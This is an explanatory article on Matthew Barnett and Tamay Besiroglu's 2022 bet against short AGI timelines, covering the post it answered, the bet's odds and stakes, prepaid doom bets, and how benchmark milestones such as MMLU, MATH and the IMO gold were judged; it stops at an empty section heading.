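# Barnett and Besiroglu's 2022 bet against short AGI timelines

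## The offer of April 2022, the post it answered and the people who accepted

On 9 April 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered on the forum LessWrong to bet up to $1,000 that AI would reach no more than one of seven listed milestones by the start of 2026 or, at different odds, by the start of 2030. Two people accepted. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December 2023, more than two years before the earlier deadline.

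The bet was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Writers differ widely on how capable an AI must be to count as AGI, which causes much of the trouble in this dispute. In 2023, after he had conceded, Barnett said his median date for AGI was about 2025 if the term meant scoring very highly on college exams, and 2047 if it meant radically transforming the human condition.

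A person's AI timelines are the probabilities they give to AGI, or some comparable milestone, arriving by various dates. In this argument, "short" timelines put it roughly three to seven years after 2022. Takeoff is how AI gets from about human ability to far beyond it. In the discussion under *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2022), Barnett described two views of takeoff. People who expect a fast takeoff think that a minimal "seed" AI, able to rewrite its own code, could improve itself into superintelligence. People who expect a slow one think that the world changes only when AI can automate a wide range of labour, so large economic effects show up along the way. Barnett expected a slow takeoff, though short timelines are compatible with either view.

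LessWrong is a forum for people interested in human rationality, AI and risks to humanity's survival. Readers vote posts up or down, and the tally is the post's karma. Many users also follow effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good. By 2022 its funders were putting large sums into AI safety, so if its leaders changed their minds about timelines, they could redirect grants and careers.

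Barnett and Besiroglu both followed AI research and accepted that AI was improving. Besiroglu describes his interests as the economics of computing and big-picture trends in machine learning, and in 2022 he co-wrote a paper which found that the computation used in training runs was doubling every five to six months. Barnett wrote on LessWrong about forecasting AI. Both later published with Epoch AI, a research group that measures such trends.

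### The fire-alarm post

They were responding to a post from the same week, *It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm*, by a user called Not Relevant (2022). Based on "the past week's worth of papers", Not Relevant saw a more than 30% chance that AI systems would reach "extremely dangerous levels of capability" in only three to seven years, driven by growth in computing power and the priorities of the organisations building AI. In an earlier, stronger version, preserved in a reader's comment, Not Relevant wrote that a fast takeoff was "quite likely" already under way and that AGI was two to five years off. Not Relevant later admitted using the term "fast takeoff" incorrectly.

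One of the papers was Google's announcement of PaLM, a very large language model. Two more links were to threads by the robotics researchers Andy Zeng and Karol Hausman, on combining language models with vision and with robots. Marginal Revolution's *When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?* has an April 2022 copy of the list, which includes a fourth item no longer in the post, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2. DALL-E 2 was striking but had obvious gaps. When asked for a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid to the right, it produced pictures with the general feel of the request but the wrong arrangement, as the examples in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* show.

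Asked why these results should change anyone's views so much, Not Relevant answered that the behaviours in the papers made up a large part of what one would need to build something like AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, for the real world. Not Relevant thought combining them would almost certainly fail at first, but gave it a better than 30% chance of working with about five years of parallel research. Not Relevant never produced a fuller write-up, partly for lack of time and partly to avoid giving irresponsible readers a research plan. One reader reasonably objected that a movement cannot change its whole strategy unless its members know the evidence.

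The number was less unusual than the tone of the post suggested. One commenter pointed out that forecasters on the website Metaculus then gave a 25% chance of AGI before April 2029, though another noted that a stricter definition moved the dates back by around a decade. AI researchers expected a much longer wait. In a survey that the group AI Impacts released later in 2022, their median date for human-level AI was 2059.

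Most of the objections were to the alarm itself. Not Relevant argued that nobody knew how to build a goal-directed AI that would let people switch it off, and wanted effective altruists to turn to advocacy among AI experts to get limits on the use of computing power. Not Relevant also asked who could sound such an alarm in practice, and suggested Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of the funder Open Philanthropy. Someone who knew several of the movement's leaders replied that there was no plan to advocate for, and feared that the community would use up its influence and achieve nothing. Another commenter thought that even a successful alarm would most likely lead governments to rush out badly aimed bans and shift power from researchers to agencies that effective altruists did not control.

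Barnett and Besiroglu gave much the same reason for replying. They thought the 30% claim was "strongly overstated" and worried that the attention the post was getting would lead the movement's leaders to "try something hasty and ill-considered".

On 10 April, the day after the offer, Not Relevant retracted the post's call for an alarm, calling the post "rash and ill-conceived". Not Relevant explicitly stood by its probability of roughly human-level AGI, the part Barnett and Besiroglu were betting against, but conceded that AGI built in this way might not improve itself suddenly. In a comment on the offer, a reader suggested that the two had attacked a straw man, since the claim's own author had abandoned it. Barnett answered that the post had around 140 karma before they wrote theirs and that the retraction came afterwards.

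### What they offered

The offerers would win if AI met no more than one of these seven conditions by the deadline:

- A model scores above 80% on every task in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.
- A laboratory trains a single model with more than 10^30 arithmetic operations, or with hardware that would cost $1 billion at cloud-computing prices.
- A model scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, without a calculator.
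- A model solves more than 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt.
- An AI system wins a gold medal under the rules of the IMO Grand Challenge, which uses the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- A robot loads and empties an ordinary dishwasher reliably, at close to human speed and without breaking anything.
- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

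None of these is AGI, as Barnett and Besiroglu knew. Barnett explained that he wanted markers that people could bet on whether they expected a fast or a slow takeoff. Someone who expects a fast takeoff may think AI will have almost no economic effect until AGI arrives, and so would reject a bet on economic growth, but should still expect AI to do well on benchmarks before then.

Takers could bet at even odds with a deadline of 1 January 2026, or at 3:1 in the offerers' favour with a deadline of 1 January 2030. The 3:1 odds meant that a taker had to put up three dollars for each dollar the offerers staked. Several readers doubted that a bet on those terms contradicted a 30% claim.

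### Who accepted, and who thought they had

Barnett confirmed two bets in a comment. Tomás B. took the 2026 version, with each side staking $500. Nathan Helm-Burger took the 2030 version, staking $1,500 against $500. Across both bets, Barnett and Besiroglu stood to lose $1,000 or win $2,000.

Helm-Burger first proposed stakes of $3,000 against $1,000, then halved them because someone else had also taken the bet. When a reader suggested that he get his money up front, he replied that the sum was too small to affect his life and that he wanted to convince people he took his beliefs seriously. He added that he was betting on frightening progress by 2030, not on the end of the world. Tomás B. noticed that only he had taken the even-odds bet and supposed this should worry him, but he wrote that he still "foolishly" thought he would win.

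Other people tried to take the bet too. The most surprising was Not Relevant, who thanked the offerers for a constructive reply and wrote, "I think I'll take you up on the 2026 version at 1:1 odds." In the future Not Relevant had in mind, only two of the seven milestones, the MMLU and APPS conditions, looked likely to be met, though the two mathematics conditions were also plausible. A second commenter would take the 2030 bet but wanted a clause voiding it if the major laboratories deliberately slowed their work on AGI. A third asked whether the offerers meant to split their $1,000 among everyone who came forward by some date, or whether it was already too late.

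None of the three is among the confirmed bets, most likely because two stakes of $500 had used up the $1,000. In the second case there was no agreement to confirm anyway, because the reply added a new term that the offerers would have had to accept. Readers could not have learned any of this from the post. One would-be taker found out only when Barnett conceded and the man wrote that he too had taken the bet. Barnett answered that, as far as he knew, the man had only said he was open to it. The man agreed. He had never been sure whether a reply was enough to make a bet or whether the offerers would follow up with each person.

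Barnett and Besiroglu defined a major mistake by a Tesla and specified how to adjust the price of computing for inflation. They did not say how many takers they wanted, how much each could stake, when the offer closed, or whether a bet existed before they had confirmed it by name.

The omission matters because people later treated the number of takers as evidence. Looking back, Barnett was surprised that more people had not wanted to bet against him, and a reader wondered whether people really held the short timelines they talked about. Having only two confirmed bets is weak evidence that they didn't, because the money had run out and others were still asking to join. However, one user offered to match the bet at almost any volume, with better odds for the takers, and no one accepted in the thread. He had asked people to contact him privately, so it is hard to say how much unmet demand there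 was.

### A bet without an argument

The harshest criticism was mostly about the post's lack of argument, not the terms of the bet. Barnett and Besiroglu had given no reasons for expecting AGI to take longer, and one commenter asked how a post without arguments could be constructive or persuade anyone. Another called it "epistemically weak", while allowing that its conclusion might be right. This critic saw a large gap between "AGI won't come before 2030" and "EA leaders should not raise an alarm", which the offer did not address. The critic thought it would have been better to point out that the 30% claim was extraordinary and lacked the proof it needed. The voting bothered the critic most, because readers seemed to be approving the post out of support for its side, even though it did not try to make a case.

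The title and placement made this worse. LessWrong's moderators promote some posts to the front page and leave others on the author's personal blog, where fewer people see them. They had promoted the offer but not the post it answered, and one reader complained that this gave the offer extra karma and made it look more widely supported. A moderator admitted to "some weirdness" in this, but thought the earlier post mainly made a political point about what a community should do, while the offer made a straightforward claim about the world. The offer's original title and framing were also about what EA leaders should do, however, and the moderator who had promoted it said they were a poor fit for the front page and proposed a plainer title. Barnett adopted that title almost word for word. The two critics who had objected most fully to the offer both said the new title was an improvement.

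Barnett defended the post, saying they had meant it "as a bet, and only a bet". He thought it odd to demand an argument with every bet. He said that explaining one's views on AI timelines properly takes many hours, and that fewer people would offer bets if they had to do this each time. Another user said it would be sad if anyone on the site felt the need to apologise for betting on an opinion.

This seems right as a rule for bets in general. An offer to bet shows readers that someone will risk money at these odds, and it would be a loss if only people with time to write an essay could make one. The rule works less well as a defence of this post, which opened by opposing a course of action and presented the bet as a way to "substantiate" the disagreement. Readers therefore had some reason to take it for an argument. Barnett partly conceded this. He agreed that the post had not justified the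 bet as a reply to Not Relevant, and said he hoped to write something longer and more nuanced. That December, he published a post explaining why his timelines had become shorter.

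## Choosing odds, stakes and a time of payment

A bet's break-even probability is the chance of winning at which a bettor neither gains nor loses money on average. It equals the bettor's own stake divided by the sum of both stakes. In the 2026 bet each side put up $500, so each needed a 50% chance of winning to break even. In the 2030 bet the offerers risked $500 to win $1,500, so they needed 500/(500 + 1,500), or 25%. Helm-Burger, on the other side, needed 75%.

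When Barnett confirmed the two bets, he put his chance of losing the 2030 one above 50% but thought it would still make money on average. This was possible because he stood to win $1,500 but lose only $500. If his chance of winning were 40%, for example, his average gain would be 0.4 × $1,500 − 0.6 × $500 = $300.

Later in 2022, after a new result on the MATH benchmark, Barnett put his chances of winning at 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet. These are the break-even probabilities, so by his estimate the expected profit on each bet had fallen to zero.

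The two offers were also more similar than they look. One reader guessed that anyone who gave the milestones a 50% chance by 2026 should give them about 75% by 2030. This is about right if the yearly chance of AI meeting the milestones stays constant, since a 50% chance after 3.7 years implies a 76% chance after 7.7. A taker who expected progress to speed up should have preferred the later deadline, leaving aside the drawback of waiting longer for the money.

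### Did the odds contradict the 30% claim?

Not Relevant had claimed a more than 30% chance of dangerous AI within three to seven years. A commenter on the offer roughly agreed but wouldn't have taken the bet. These positions are consistent because a person can be 30% sure of dangerous AI without being 75% sure that AI will meet two of the conditions on Barnett and Besiroglu's list.

Barnett replied that the conditions "fall well short of AGI", so Not Relevant ought to give them far more than 30%. He also thought the even-odds bet for 2026 directly challenged Not Relevant's remark that big changes would be obvious within three years. The commenter agreed that the easier milestones deserved a higher probability, but called an increase from 30% to 70% or more "a big jump".

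The size of the jump depends on what happens if dangerous AI doesn't arrive. Suppose a reader is certain that AI will meet at least two conditions if it becomes dangerous by 2030. Those futures contribute 30 percentage points, and the other 45 must come from the remaining 70%. The reader therefore has to think that AI has a 64% chance (0.45/0.70) of meeting two conditions even if it does not become dangerous by 2030. The same calculation gives 29% for the 2026 bet, which is too low because much of Not Relevant's window falls after that deadline.

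So the bet depended heavily on how hard the milestones were without AGI, and Not Relevant made no claim about that in the post. Barnett himself thought AI would more likely than not meet two of them by 2030, but not transform the world until decades later. Someone could therefore agree with Barnett about AGI and still bet against him, or agree with Not Relevant and decline the bet. I think the commenter was right about the logic, but Barnett's reply does show that people with short timelines should have found the bet more attractive than the 30% figure suggests. He also said that good concrete bets on timelines are "really damn hard" to devise, and invited his critics to try.

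### How "two or more of seven" adds up

Having seven conditions makes the probabilities harder to judge. Suppose each condition has a 25% chance of being met, independently of the others. The chance that AI meets none is 0.75⁷, or 13.3%, and the chance that it meets exactly one is 7 × 0.25 × 0.75⁶, or 31.1%. That leaves a little over 55% for two or more, so the offerers would probably lose even though each condition was unlikely to be met.

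Now suppose that the seven conditions are either all met or all unmet. The chance of two or more being met is then the same as the chance of any one, 25%. The assumption also matters for a taker such as Helm-Burger, who needed a 75% chance of winning. Each condition would need a chance of only about 34% if they were independent, but 75% if they were all met or unmet together.

Independence is only an illustrative assumption, because real milestones are correlated. Better language models would help with the knowledge test, the mathematics problems and the programming problems, but might do little for a robot unloading a dishwasher. One reader of Barnett and Besiroglu's offer suggested that an ability a network develops for one task may turn out to work for another, making scores on the second task jump suddenly. This reader expected scores of something like 99%, 40%, 98% and 80% on four tasks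 just before AGI, and so thought several of the conditions were poor markers for anyone who expected uneven progress.

### Why money is a poor stake

Other readers objected to the prize. One asked what there was to win if AGI came before 2030, since neither side would then care about the bet. Another wrote that "money is worth nothing to the dead".

If a dollar won in a world of very advanced AI is worth half as much to the taker as a dollar lost in an ordinary one, the break-even probability in the 2030 bet rises from 75% to 86%. If it is worth a tenth as much, the probability rises to 97%. This difference in value matters less here than it would in a bet on extinction, because AI could meet two of the seven conditions without making money less useful.

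Economists disagree about what upheaval would do to the value of savings. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that real interest rates should rise if people expect very powerful AI soon, whether they expect it to go well or badly. People who think they will soon be much richer, or dead, have less reason to save. But in a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI automates most human labour and growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. A person who expects upheaval but not extinction therefore can't assume that money won in 2030 will be worth little.

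A taker who set aside $1,500 in April 2022 and won in January 2030 would have gained $500, a return of 33%, or about 3.8% a year. The reader who mentioned the dead called this "measly" and said index funds should do better. At 5% a year the same $1,500 would have grown by almost $690, so even a taker certain of winning would have had reason to invest the money instead.

This problem affects prediction markets in general. In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Maresca (2026) describes a trader who can pay 50 cents for a contract that she thinks has a 60% chance of paying a dollar. She expects to make ten cents whether the market settles tomorrow or in five years. Maresca had language models trade in simulated markets. When he moved settlement from four days away to two years away, the share of their wealth they put into the market fell from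 75% to 17%. Paying them interest on their positions raised it to 62%. The longer wait made prices less accurate by only 0.72 percentage points, so its main effect was to reduce how much the models put in. Human bettors face the same incentive, though they may not respond to it as language models do.

Barnett and Besiroglu paid no interest, but their published terms didn't require a deposit either, so each side had to trust the other to pay. A taker could leave the $1,500 in an index fund until the bet was settled, in which case the 3.8% figure doesn't apply.

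### Payment in advance

Someone who expects catastrophe can ask to be paid first. In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who has long warned that it could wipe out humanity. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI beyond human control has not ended the world by the start of 2030 (Caplan 2017). Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface then.

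A real interest rate of about 5.5% would also double your money over 13 years. Caplan said he saw the bet mainly as a bet that rates would stay below that. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan, though he saw some point in two well-known people going on record. Yudkowsky warned against reading much into it. He had lost two large bets in 2016, Caplan kept winning his, and the idea had begun as a joke about using Caplan's luck to save the world.

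Vasco Grilo and Greg Colbourn made a larger bet in 2024, described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€* (Grilo, 2024). Grilo had given most of his past donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety but had come to prefer animal welfare. Colbourn thought AGI was at most five years away and about 90% likely to lead to doom. Grilo paid €10,000 to PauseAI, a group Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organisation he chooses in January 2028.

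Grilo worked out his break-even point by comparing the bet with investing in global stocks, which had returned about 5% a year after inflation since 1900. At that rate, €1 becomes €1.20 over 3.67 years. The bet would return €2 for each €1 if Colbourn paid in full, so Grilo needed to receive at least 60% of what he was due. He put the yearly risk of human extinction at one in ten million, so in practice breaking even depended on whether Colbourn would pay.

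In 2026 Colbourn accepted another bet, this time with Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, who paid him $250 for an inflation-adjusted $500 at the start of 2030. The three bets have the same ratio of two to one, but the time allowed makes them very different as loans:

| Bet | Paid in advance | Owed if the world survives, before inflation | Time | Equivalent real interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
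| Caplan–Yudkowsky | $100 | $200 | 13 years | 5.5% a year |
| Grilo–Colbourn | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.67 years | about 21% a year |
| Caplan–Colbourn | $250 | $500 | under 4 years | over 18% a year |

Someone offered rates like the last two might do better to borrow from a bank. Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave a 50% chance that a "point of no return" would come by 2030, had already raised this problem in *How can I bet on short timelines?* (2020). He wrote that money was worth roughly nothing to him after that point, so a low-interest loan was better for him than even a prepaid bet. He would repay neither if the world ended, and the loan would cost him less if it survived. In the discussion under Grilo's post, Zach Stein-Perlman made the same argument to Colbourn, who he thought could borrow €10,000 and repay about €15,000 after four years.

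Colbourn answered that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income. He could borrow against cryptocurrency, at about 10% a year and possibly much more later. He also thought that money given to PauseAI in 2024 would do far more good than twice as much in 2028, and he wanted to show publicly how serious he was. Another commenter disliked this last motive, because a bet made for publicity is weaker evidence of what the bettor believes. Caplan thinks pessimists would borrow massively to enjoy their final years if they took their own view seriously, and says he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. But lenders usually want collateral or a steady income, so the lack of such loans is poor evidence that pessimists aren't afraid.

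Collateral is also a problem in a prepaid bet. A sceptic may reasonably want security, because the pessimist expects to be dead before the debt falls due. But a pessimist who has to lock up €20,000 to receive €10,000 has less to spend than before. One commenter told Colbourn that he would do better to donate his own money. Colbourn considered using his house as collateral, but had heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract. Grilo's bet relies on trust, which he found easier because the money was going to causes each bettor cared about.

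The loan argument has less force against a bet on milestones. A taker who wins the bet keeps the payment, but would still have to repay a bank loan after a model passed a mathematics test. For the 2030 bet, the offerers could have paid $500 at the start and received $2,000 back if they won, without changing either side's gains or losses. If they did win, the taker would have been borrowing at about 20% a year. That is expensive for someone who only wants cash, but it could be worth it to someone confident enough of winning.

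### Repeated short contracts

The offer included another way round the long wait. Besiroglu, posting as Tamay (2022), in *Tamay's Shortform*, had proposed a procedure for people who disagree about a distant event but want to settle sooner. He suggested five-year periods, which the offer shortened to two. It works like this:

1. Two people bet on the event at agreed odds.
2. At the end of the period, each gives a current probability to a trusted intermediary, who announces both at the same time.
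3. They can then end the bet. The person whose side the average of the two reports has moved towards receives a payment in proportion to the move.
4. Each must accept follow-up bets at odds based on the probability they reported.
5. If they don't settle, they repeat the process until they do or the event is decided.

Besiroglu didn't give an exact formula, but a simple version could work as follows. The 2030 bet has $2,000 at stake in total, and its starting odds put the chance of two or more milestones at 75%. If the taker reports 90% after two years and the offerers report 70%, the average is 80%. That is five points above the starting figure, so the offerers pay the taker 5% of $2,000, or $100.

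The taker has a reason to exaggerate, because if they really believed 80%, an honest report would have left the average at 75% and earned them nothing. The follow-up bets are meant to prevent this. They let the offerers make the taker pay $900 for a contract worth $1,000 if AI reaches the milestones, which the taker privately values at only $800. The expected loss of $100 cancels the gain from exaggerating, so in this version the follow-up bet has to be more than half the size of the original for honesty to be more profitable. Besiroglu said only that follow-ups should be relatively large, perhaps "a non-trivial fraction" of the existing bets. He agreed with a commenter, MichaelStJules, that each person should have to accept either side.

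MichaelStJules was still not convinced. If the taker believed 95% from the start and the offerers believed 70%, honest reports would average 82.5%, and the taker would collect $150 even if nobody had learned anything. Besiroglu answered that whoever gets the more favourable odds has an advantage in any bet. MichaelStJules agreed but replied that the payments would then be weak evidence of which way opinion is moving. He suggested using a market where people can cash out early, or betting on how a public forecast will change.

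Another commenter, Dagon, doubted the whole approach, arguing that bettors often think each other irrational. Dagon saw no reason why their reports should get closer to the truth when nothing has tested the claim, and thought they should instead bet on near-future events on which their views differ. Kokotajlo had suggested a different prize in *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines?* (kokotajlod, 2020). He proposed paying people with longer timelines in exchange for two hours of discussion, or for a promise to admit publicly that he had been right if they later came to share his view.

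Barnett's confirmation of the two bets mentions neither advance payment nor two-year contracts, only the stakes, the odds and the deadlines.

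## Writing the seven conditions and judging whether they were met

Barnett and Besiroglu gave each condition a one-line description and longer resolution criteria for deciding whether AI had met it. They excluded any benchmark result that involved cheating, including breaking the rules in the benchmark's original paper or training a model on some of the test questions. By these rules, AI had most likely met two conditions, MATH and Olympiad, by 1 January 2026. Barnett and Besiroglu would therefore have lost both bets even if they had never conceded, unless one reads the cheating clause very strictly.

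Shortly before he conceded, Barnett reviewed the list and was "quite shocked" to find poor reasoning behind almost every item. He thought most of the conditions were too easy to meet. Some were also badly written, and the wording of one made it much harder to meet than he intended.

### MMLU and its wrong answers

Each MMLU question has four options, and many come from practice tests for university and graduate-school exams. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 44% when the benchmark came out in 2020, according to *Language models surprised us*. The 80% bar applied to each subject separately, and a public document had to show the scores.

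Barnett later decided this was a low bar, because guessing alone gives 25% and the trend pointed to scores above 90% within a few years. A model that knows 73% of the answers and guesses the rest would score about 80%. One reader disagreed because ordinary people score only about 35% on the test, while experts score about 90%.

Barnett and Besiroglu were thinking mainly of the average across subjects. GPT-4 averaged 86.4%, which *AI forecasting two years in* gives as the best result by mid-2023, and a reader of the offer announced that MMLU was "down". A model with a high average can still score far below 80% on one subject, and Barnett asked whether OpenAI had published a score for every subject. The same question applies to o1-preview, which averaged 92.3% in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), where the chart shows only seven subjects.

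Virology was one such subject. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 questions from each subject. They found faults in 57 of the virology questions, including 33 where the answer marked as correct was wrong. One question in the set included a recommendation to send the American army to West Africa to prevent outbreaks of Ebola. The best models of 2024 scored about 60% on virology overall, but around 90% on the questions without faults.

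The experts found 33 wrong answers in the answer key for 100 questions picked at random from the virology test's 166, so the key for the other 66 probably contains about 22 more. A model that answered every question correctly would then score around 67%. If the 33 were the only errors, it would score 133/166, or 80.1%, just enough to pass. Knowing more virology wouldn't raise the score. A model could score higher by reproducing the wrong answers, but it would most likely have learned them from the test itself, which counts as cheating.

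So AI almost certainly hadn't met this condition as written, and probably never will. In 2024, AI also fell short in other subjects. The best of the ten leading models that Gema and colleagues compared scored 75% on professional law and 65% on college chemistry. Excluding the faulty questions raised the top scores to 77% and 76%, still below 80%. Later models have probably passed 80% on the sound questions, but the offer had no rule for correcting a faulty test.

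The cheating clause causes a smaller difficulty. The original MMLU code worked out a model's answer from the probabilities the model gave to each option. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), which tests every subject in the same way, has models write the letter instead, because some companies don't release the probabilities. Read very literally, the original rules could forbid this, though it's hard to imagine anyone refusing to pay over it.

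### MATH and the contamination rule

The MATH condition required an average above 90% without a calculator or any program that runs code. Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on the benchmark, had explained that a solver with such a program rarely needs to be clever.

When Barnett wrote the condition, he relied on what other people had said about MATH, including its creators, who called it difficult. The best published score had been 6.9%. Then in June 2022 Google announced Minerva, a language model trained for quantitative problems, which scored above 50%. Barnett downloaded the questions and read them. A large share involved putting numbers into a formula, and he later estimated that these made up about 80% of the test. He also noticed that the 6.9% came from a version of GPT-2, a small and already outdated model, so it was weak evidence of what the best models of 2022 could do.

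Barnett said he had mainly learned that MATH was easy, and his median date for AGI moved by only a few years. A commenter who had bet against him thought it should move further, reasoning that if the old score was low only because nobody had tested a good model properly, language models had already been better at mathematics than Barnett believed. The commenter offered a second bet with something harder in place of MATH. Barnett declined because he didn't want to spend time looking for a replacement.

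He was not the only one to misjudge it. Alexander Wei, who later led OpenAI's work on the Olympiad, predicted in 2021 that the best MATH score in July 2025 would be 30%, and thought everyone else was too optimistic, as he recalled in a post quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). The best score had already reached 69.6% by mid-2023. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that its o1 model scored 94.8% with one answer per problem, and that MATH no longer distinguished between the leading models.

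That is well above 90%, so the remaining question is contamination. In the discussion under the offer, one reader linked to a paper as "significant evidence" that models had seen the MATH questions. The researchers had changed the numbers in the problems, and models did worse on the new versions. Another reader pointed out that the researchers hadn't tested people on the new versions, which can be much harder for anyone because the original numbers are often chosen to work out neatly. This reader also mentioned that the company Scale had written new questions to match GSM8k, an easier mathematics benchmark. Tests on those questions showed little sign that GPT and Claude models had memorised the originals, but did show signs that some other companies' models had.

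The cheating clause is stricter than this argument assumes. It excludes results where "some of the test examples" were in the training set, whether or not they affected the score. The MATH questions have been public for years, and a company that trains on text from the internet can hardly prove that none of them got in. The offer doesn't specify who has to prove this, but the Olympiad condition puts the burden on the taker, because it had to be "clear" that the model hadn't trained on the questions.

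Contamination should matter if it could explain the score, and here it probably can't. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States, o1 solved an average of 11.1 problems out of 15. A model that had only memorised the answers to MATH could not do that. AI had therefore met this condition by September 2024, though a determined offerer could have disputed it.

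### The Olympiad and a bet inside the bet

For the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) condition, Barnett and Besiroglu borrowed the criteria from a bet between Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. They dropped the IMO Grand Challenge's requirement that the model be open-source. According to Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%.

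Christiano and Yudkowsky staked credibility instead of money. Suppose an observer starts out trusting them equally. If AI wins gold, the observer should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano, because Yudkowsky gave that outcome twice the probability (16% to 8%). If it doesn't, Christiano should get only about 1.1 times as much weight as Yudkowsky (92% to 84%). Some readers thought a single contest shouldn't change anyone's trust that much. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable to update less, since neither of them had thought about the question very carefully.

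Christiano, who had competed in the IMO himself, at first thought a gold medal for an AI was well over five years away. He raised his probability the same week, after looking up past problems and medal thresholds. Barnett later cited Daniel Paleka for the view that Christiano had still made gold sound too hard. A former silver medallist, very likely Paleka, explained why under Christiano's post. Existing algebra programs could probably solve most of the geometry problems once someone had translated them, and in some years two of the six problems are geometry. A program would then need to solve only an easy combinatorics problem and one other to have a chance at gold. In 2015 a specialised system might have got 35 of the 42 points without coming close to solving the hardest problem.

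As the 2025 contest approached, Christiano gave more detailed rules on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a question on a prediction-market website that uses play money. His fullest statement is in an earlier copy of the Manifold page:

- The company must have built the system before the contest and must not adjust it after seeing the problems.
- The system has 4.5 hours for each day's three problems.
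- Only complete solutions count, so it can't collect partial credit.
- It can write many candidate proofs, but must choose one to submit.
- The company can grade the answers itself if its conclusion is defensible.

In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems for 28 points, a silver medal, but needed two to three days of computation. Because of the time limit, this result would not have met the condition even in a year when 28 points was enough for gold.

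In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, the threshold for gold. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that Google's model worked directly from the official problem statements within the 4.5-hour limit. IMO coordinators marked its answers and confirmed that they were complete and correct, but did not check the system that produced them. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes Wei's statement that OpenAI's model worked under the same time limits without tools or internet access. Three former medallists marked each proof for OpenAI and had to agree on the score.

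The mathematician Terence Tao warned against comparing such results too simply. He pointed out that a team of students would do far better if their leader could give them hints, choose the best of six answers or quietly withdraw when they failed. He wouldn't comment on any result whose methods the company hadn't disclosed in advance. Google had given its model general hints and a collection of good solutions to other problems, and let it explore several approaches in parallel.

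This is a good reason to be cautious about what the medals show, but it is a weaker objection to the bet, because Christiano's rules allowed a system to try many approaches and choose among them. He had also said he would trust a company that made its attempt within a week of the contest, unless there was a clear sign that it had adjusted its system after failing. He required the system to exist by 15 July. OpenAI announced its result on 19 July and Google on 21 July, so both attempts fit his terms. The problems were new, so it is very unlikely that either model had trained on them.

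The 2025 contest was also unusually favorable to AI. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, which ranged from 5 to 50 that year. Chen rated five of the six problems 25 or below, which had happened only once since 2000, and the sixth, which no AI system solved, 50. Epoch AI concluded that the medals mostly showed better reliability on problems of a kind AI could already solve, but AI still met the condition, which was a gold medal.

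### Programming tests and the billion-dollar training run

In the APPS condition, a program counted as a solution only if it passed every test case. Barnett later learned from DeepMind's paper on AlphaCode, its programming system, that a program could pass all the tests and still be wrong. Such programs would count under the offer's rules, so weak tests raise a bad model's score. MMLU has the opposite problem, because its wrong answer keys lower a good model's score.

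AI has become much better at programming contests. OpenAI's announcement of o1 put the model in the 89th percentile on Codeforces, a website that holds such contests, but only an APPS score counts toward the condition. Barnett wrote on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* that he would very likely lose unless something odd happened, "like people stop publishing on all the benchmarks". If no one else published an APPS score, a taker with access to a good model could have run the test and posted the result, since the offer required only "a public document".

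In a dispute over the training-run condition, the taker would name a run and the two sides would estimate how many arithmetic operations (FLOP) it had used. They would then price it at the cheapest current rate from Google, Microsoft or Amazon, in 2022 dollars. Because computing gets cheaper, current rates would understate the cost of an older run. For runs that ended more than two years earlier, they would adjust for this with either a credible estimate or a fixed 30% a year, whichever helped the taker more.

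Barnett later wrote that they would easily lose this one too if training runs kept doubling about every six months, the trend in Besiroglu's own paper. Seven doublings over three and a half years make a 128-fold increase. If prices stayed the same, a run costing about $8 million in mid-2022 would grow to $1 billion by the deadline. If prices fell by 30% a year, the starting cost would have to be about $27 million. The alternative of 10^30 FLOP was much further off. A 128-fold increase would reach it only from about 8 × 10^27 FLOP, far more than anyone had used by 2022.

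The one-line version was also easy to misread. In March 2023 a reader saw that Britain planned to spend £900 million on a supercomputer and asked whether that would meet the condition. Barnett said it wouldn't, because under the detailed rules only the cost of the training run counted, not the price of the whole machine. If a $1 billion machine lasts four years and a training run occupies it for three months, the run uses about a sixteenth of the machine's life, or some $60 million of hardware. To show that the condition was met, a taker would therefore need a credible estimate of the cost of one run, because a laboratory's total spending on computers wouldn't be enough.

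### The dishwashing robot and Tesla

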